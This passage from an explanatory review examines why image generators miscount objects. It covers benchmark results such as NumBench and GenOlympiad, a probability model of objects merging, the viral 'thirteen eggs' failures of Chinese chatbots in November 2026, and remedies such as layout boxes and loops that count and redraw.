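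Starting later raised the order for large numbers to 0.80, but the average counts were 16.8 for twelve and 17.1 for twenty-five. The measure ignores the size of each change, so the order can be high even when the effect is tiny.

The object named in the prompt affects a planted grid much more than the number does. When the grid held twenty dartboards and the prompt asked for twenty hamsters, the model could keep the layout and repaint the objects. In such tests with SD3.5-M, the newly named object replaced most of the planted ones in 75% of pictures. But the repainting often changed the count. Exactly twenty of the new object appeared in 27% of pictures, compared with 56% when the prompt named the object already in the grid.

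### The cost in image quality and the range of the tests

Planting a grid makes the picture look worse. PickScore, an automatic score based on people's preferences, fell by 0.57 to 0.85 on three sets of objects. Grids also work poorly for some objects. A grid of spice racks turned into shelving, and thin objects tended to lose their rows. FLUX.2 [klein]'s pictures kept much of the pasted look of cut-outs on a flat background. Yue and Vance present the planted grid as a way to study the model, not as a new correction method, and note that it is no more accurate than InstanceAssemble.

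All the prompts named one kind of object, and most used the same wording. The main comparison ended at thirty, and FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image might stop following numbers altogether at some higher number. Most of the experiments on model internals used SD3.5-M, so a different mechanism could limit the other models.

For future benchmarks, Yue and Vance recommend asking for four or five widely spaced numbers above ten, using the same starting noise for each object and a few dozen kinds of object. People, or a detector checked against people, should count the objects, and the report should compare the order with that of a loose estimator. The test requires control of the starting noise but not access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't run it on a commercial system that hides the noise. Yue and Vance tested no closed models.

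## Commercial systems in 2026: the NumBench results and the thirteen-egg test

Outsiders can test a commercial image generator only by sending it prompts and counting the objects in the images it returns. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues did this in *NumBench*, published in August 2026, with far more prompts than any earlier counting benchmark.

### How NumBench works

NumBench has 160,000 core prompts covering 1,600 categories of objects. Half ask for one kind of object and half for two, and every number from 1 to 100 appears equally often. Each core prompt has one version that leaves the arrangement open and another that asks for a grid, a scene or a random arrangement. Each version has a clean form and a modified form, which makes 640,000 prompts in total.

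The modified prompts add two or three terms such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". Half of the benchmark's prompts therefore describe flawed pictures, and a model that draws merged objects as prompted will lose points for its count. The prompts also give the number only in digits, which most of the models in GeckoNum handled less accurately than number words.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested nine systems. They ran SDXL, FLUX.2 [dev], CountGen and Bounded Attention on all the prompts, with four pictures for each. They ran the five commercial systems (OpenAI's image generator, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok) on a balanced set of 3,200. The OpenAI pictures date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3, so they don't show how well OpenAI's 2026 models perform.

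Three detectors score each picture. Each one adds up its confidence in every object it finds, leaving out detections below a threshold, and the average of the three sums is the estimated count n̂. For a request of n objects of one kind, the score is

1 − |n̂ − n| / n

with a minimum of zero. If a picture has exactly thirteen eggs and each detector is 80% confident in every egg, n̂ is 10.4 and the score is 0.8. Even a perfect picture can therefore score well below 1.

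The confidence threshold depends on the number of objects requested. It is 0.7 for up to three objects, then falls steadily to 0.3 at ten and stays there. A detection with a confidence of 0.4 therefore counts in a request for thirteen eggs but not in a request for three. Lowering the threshold helps to find small objects in crowds, but because the threshold depends on the request, n̂ is not an independent estimate of how many objects the image contains. For this reason, Wadhwa and colleagues don't use the score to decide whether models draw too few objects or too many.

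### Scores from 1 to 100 objects

The table gives the scores for prompts with one kind of object.

| Method | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |

CountGen's score falls by more than four-fifths from the first range to the last. For 88 requested objects, a score of 0.129 could mean an estimated count of about 11. With two kinds of object, Bounded Attention has the highest score in every range, starting at 0.641 in the first, perhaps because it keeps different subjects apart.

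The commercial systems follow the same pattern. The best scored below 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100.

These scores measure how close the count is to the requested number, not how often it is exactly right, so a program that always drew 37 objects could score about 0.83 on requests for 26 to 50. The scores also conflict with other tests. Mondal and colleagues found that CountGen had a larger average error than SDXL on requests for 30 to 200 objects, but CountGen scores higher than SDXL in every NumBench range. Differences in prompts or scoring might explain this, but nobody has checked.

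To validate the scores, three people independently counted the objects in each of 14,400 pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50 and 0.33 for 76 to 100. The correlation between the detectors' counts and the human counts was above 0.80 for requests of up to 50 objects but only about 0.40 for 76 to 100. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat requests above 50 as a stress test. The drop in scores there is too large to be only a measurement problem, but the exact scores mean little.

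They also compared how much each factor in the design matters by taking the difference between its best and worst levels as a share of the best, with the other factors held fixed. The average was 0.81 for the range of requested counts, 0.57 for layout, 0.51 for the number of kinds of object and 0.45 for appearance. Part of this ranking may come from the method, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of levels, and the first two factors have four levels each while the others have two.

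Among the three guided layouts, grids scored highest on average, at 0.45, compared with 0.32 for random arrangements and 0.31 for scenes. *NumBench* has no matching average for prompts that leave the layout open, so these scores do not show that asking for a grid improves accuracy. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, adding a grid to the prompt made the counts less accurate on average.

### A model of colliding objects

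Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation for missing objects. Suppose a picture has M places, each with room for one object at the size the image model draws it. The n requested objects land in these places independently and at random, and any that land in the same place merge into one.

The first object always has a place to itself. The second avoids it with probability 1 − 1/M, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/M, and so on. The chance that all n stay separate is

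P = (1 − 1/M)(1 − 2/M) … (1 − (n − 1)/M)

For thirteen eggs and 100 places, the chance of success is 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.88, or about 0.44. More than half of such pictures would have too few eggs, even though there are 87 more places than eggs. For four eggs, the chance is 0.94.

The expected shortfall comes from counting the empty places. A place stays empty only if all n objects miss it, which has probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. The expected number of visible objects is therefore

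E = M[1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

With thirteen eggs this gives 100 × (1 − 0.99¹³), or about 12.25, so the picture is short by 0.75 eggs on average. When there are many more places than objects, the shortfall is close to n(n − 1)/(2M), the number of pairs of objects times the chance that a given pair collides. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, so doubling the request to 26 eggs quadruples the expected shortfall to 3.0.

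A model that coordinates where it places objects would do better. If each object goes to an unused place with probability λ and lands at random otherwise, only the random placements can collide, so the shortfall is about 1 − λ times what it would be with fully random placement. With λ = 0.5, thirteen eggs would be short by 0.38 on average, and with λ = 1 no eggs would merge. Grids should raise λ, which fits their lead over the other guided layouts, although they may also help by keeping objects larger or backgrounds simpler.

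The collision model can only remove objects, so it can't explain why the twelve models in GeckoNum tended to draw too many, why a model draws the wrong kind of object, or why it returns to a habitual number. Nobody has measured M, the number of places, and the predictions depend heavily on it. With 50 places instead of 100, the chance of thirteen separate eggs falls from 0.44 to 0.18.

In Yue and Vance's test with smaller objects, SD3.5-M had more room but still drew no more objects when asked for thirty than when asked for twelve. This is evidence against collisions as the main cause. Collisions probably explain some missing objects in crowded pictures, but not why the count stops rising with the number requested.

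### Thirteen eggs

In November 2026, a user of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao posted that it kept failing to produce a picture of thirteen eggs, admitting the mistake each time but not correcting it. Users soon reported the same problem with Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qianwen, and the topic began trending on Chinese social media.

In *生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？* (2026), an Upstream News reporter tried Doubao, Yuanbao and Qianwen on 19 November. Asked for thirteen eggs, Doubao produced twelve in neat rows. Asked for fourteen, it replied that it would add one egg to the previous picture, and produced thirteen. It also got fourteen roses and fourteen basketballs wrong. Yuanbao and Qianwen made errors as well. Doubao's customer service suggested starting a new conversation or using the dedicated image tool, but the number of eggs was still wrong.

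According to Science and Technology Daily, in *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？* (2026), one user tried nine image models, and four drew thirteen eggs correctly the first time. The article's text doesn't name the models. If the nine are treated as a sample, four successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 14% and 79%.

Wang Jinqiao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, said that mainstream models succeed 30–50% of the time in a single attempt at drawing more than ten objects of one kind. China National Radio interviewed him for *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板* (2026). His more precise-looking figure also circulated, but he attributed it to public industry tests without naming any.

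The 30–50% figure is best read as an expert's estimate. Published measurements suggest that it is too high for requests above ten in general. Qwen-Image, the most accurate of the five models Yue and Vance tested, produced the exact number in 21% of pictures when asked for 12 to 30 objects. It reached 63% for twelve objects, however, so 30–50% is believable for thirteen eggs from a strong model.

### Testing the explanations

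Li Bohan of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics told Science and Technology Daily that diffusion models have no built-in counting logic. Li said they may recognize "13" in the prompt, but they don't create objects one by one and check the total. This describes the sampling process fairly. Yue and Vance found that SD3.5-M's text encoder preserves the order of large numbers, which supports the distinction between recognizing a number and drawing that many objects.

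But the lack of a counter can't be the whole explanation, because the small models that Jeong and colleagues trained on MOSAIC also had no counter and still learned to draw up to ten spheres reliably.

Both articles note that eggs usually come in cartons of standard sizes, such as 12, 16 or 30, so thirteen eggs are rare in training pictures. This could explain why Doubao drew twelve. Guo and colleagues found a similar bias toward familiar scenes when models added extra trees to city streets.

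Cartons may influence which wrong number appears, but they are probably not the main cause of the errors, because models also fail with other objects. Doubao failed with roses and basketballs, and Yue and Vance found wrong counts when prompts asked for large numbers of cribs, koalas or chandeliers. China National Radio listed 12, 15 and 16 as typical wrong answers for thirteen eggs, and 15 is not one of the standard carton sizes it gives. A direct test would compare eggs in a carton with loose eggs, and eggs with objects that nobody sells by the dozen.

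Wang suggested that thirteen is hard because it is prime, so thirteen eggs can't form a rectangle with several equal rows, and models tend to produce regular arrangements. Yue and Vance's experiments give good support for that tendency. When Qwen-Image drew large groups with the exact number of objects requested, most of the pictures were complete grids.

Whether the requested number is prime does not seem to matter in itself. On GeckoNum, GPT-4o was about as accurate with seven objects as with eight, and FLUX.1-pro was more accurate with seven. Sixteen objects can be arranged in a square grid, yet Qwen-Image drew sixteen correctly only 25% of the time. Doubao could draw thirteen eggs, since it produced thirteen when the reporter asked for fourteen, but it did not do so when asked for thirteen.

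**Missing outlines.** Wang also said that training photographs rarely come with an outline of every egg, so models don't learn how a number corresponds to separate objects that may overlap. Ngo and colleagues found that training with the full shapes of hidden objects helps in crowded scenes. The MOSAIC models learned from the number alone, so outlines aren't always necessary. But the spheres in their images never overlapped, so outlines may matter more for a pile of eggs.

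To get thirteen eggs, Wang recommends asking for them scattered on a table, which avoids the carton, or in rows of five, five and three. Science and Technology Daily suggests five, four and four, with clear gaps. Nobody has published a test of this wording on the chatbots, and similar wording helped little in the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Yue and Vance.

### Scores for current models

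Counting is close to solved on the original GenEval, where prompts specify two to four objects. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists counting scores of 39% for SDXL, 79% for FLUX.1-dev, 85% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 89% for Qwen-Image. Automatic prompt rewriting raises Qwen-Image's score to 93%.

Scores this high depend as much on the detector as on the models. GPT-Image-1 is the image generator OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. When Zhao and colleagues had people count the objects in GPT-4o's pictures, an average of 97.5% were correct for two, three and four objects. The prompts differed, but a gap of twelve points suggests that GenEval marks many correct pictures wrong. Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 (2025) to replace it because the original evaluator had become less reliable on pictures from newer models, and *EPIC* uses GenEval 2 as its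 main test for that reason.

Harder prompts separate the current systems better. In October 2026 Hu, Bell and Zheng published *GenOlympiad*, a set of 801 prompts chosen because leading models fail them. One of its nine categories, "quantity and precision", includes requests for large numbers of objects, such as 35. The category also covers ratios, angles and instrument readings, so its scores do not measure counting alone. The strict score is the share of prompts for which a picture meets every hard requirement, and the partial score gives credit for meeting some of them.

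| System | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 17.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 25.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 6.8 | 18.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 3.1 | 7.1 |
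| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (open) | 1.4 | 7.5 |

OpenAI's image models have improved from 2.7 to 13.2, with most of the gain in the latest version. The average category has only 89 prompts, so the difference between Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 probably amounts to three or four pictures. The gap between these two and the open models is much larger.

The true gap may be even larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash draws a box around each object, and a program counts the boxes. If Gemini can't place the boxes reliably, for instance because many objects overlap, Hu and colleagues drop the prompt from the image model's score. Weaker models lost more prompts this way, and some of the dropped pictures were probably failures.

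### Planning the picture before drawing it

For some of the systems, it is unclear how far these results apply to diffusion models. SDXL, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image are diffusion models in the broad sense that includes rectified flow. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* describes the newer FLUX 3 as a diffusion transformer trained by flow matching, the family of methods that includes rectified flow. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable descriptions of their current image models. A chatbot may also rewrite the user's prompt before sending it to an image model, so a picture with the wrong number of eggs doesn't show which component failed.

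Rewriting the prompt can make a large difference. In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score for quantity and precision from 13.2 to 24.3, while a smaller rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, raised it only to 16.7. Part of the gain may come from working out ratios and angles in advance rather than from more accurate counts.

GPT-6 Astra writes a web page whose code draws the picture, without using an image model. To draw thirteen eggs, the code can run a loop thirteen times. This approach got the best strict score in the category, although most pictures still failed some requirement. The pictures also look plainer. An automatic judge rated their appearance 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

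Specifying a box for each object is a compromise between writing code and writing an ordinary prompt. In *BBQ-to-Image*, Kachlon, Visheratin and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to follow numeric boxes and colour values in a structured caption, which a vision-language model can produce from a short prompt. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* also accepts boxes. According to Runware, which sells access to the model, the user includes a table in the prompt that gives each element an identifier and a box on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For thirteen eggs, the table would have thirteen entries, which ordinary software can count before the model generates the image.

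No public test seems to show how often FLUX 3 Image then draws exactly thirteen. Results from earlier layout-conditioned models suggest that boxes help a lot but don't guarantee the right number, since even InstanceAssemble got it wrong in about a third of Yue and Vance's pictures.

### Checking and repairing the picture

Li told China National Radio that his longer-term remedy is to divide the work. A language model would interpret the request, an image model would draw the picture, and a vision model would count the objects and send wrong pictures back for correction, with a person making the final check where necessary. CountLoop already works in much the same way, but without the human check.

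Counting errors limit how well such a loop works. In an experiment that Gao Huan of Chongqing Normal University described to Upstream News, an open Qwen vision model counted 10 to 20 objects per picture and was right 10.0% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 50.4% when the researchers drew lines dividing each picture into four regions. Marking up the picture also helped the judge used by Hu and colleagues. On 117 hard questions, it agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time when it first drew boxes or guide lines.

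Suppose 40% of first attempts at thirteen eggs are right, and the counter accepts 90% of the right pictures and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 pictures, it accepts 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted pictures are right. Generating more pictures makes it more likely that the counter will accept one, but only a better counter or a better image model can raise that 75%.

Redrawing the whole picture after a failed check can replace one wrong number with another. Science and Technology Daily advises redrawing only the faulty part, and Black Forest Labs advertises that FLUX 3 Image can edit a finished picture one box at a time and leave the rest where it was. If the counter finds twelve eggs, the program could add a box for one more egg in an empty part of the table. That should work better for loose eggs than for a full carton, which has no room for a thirteenth.
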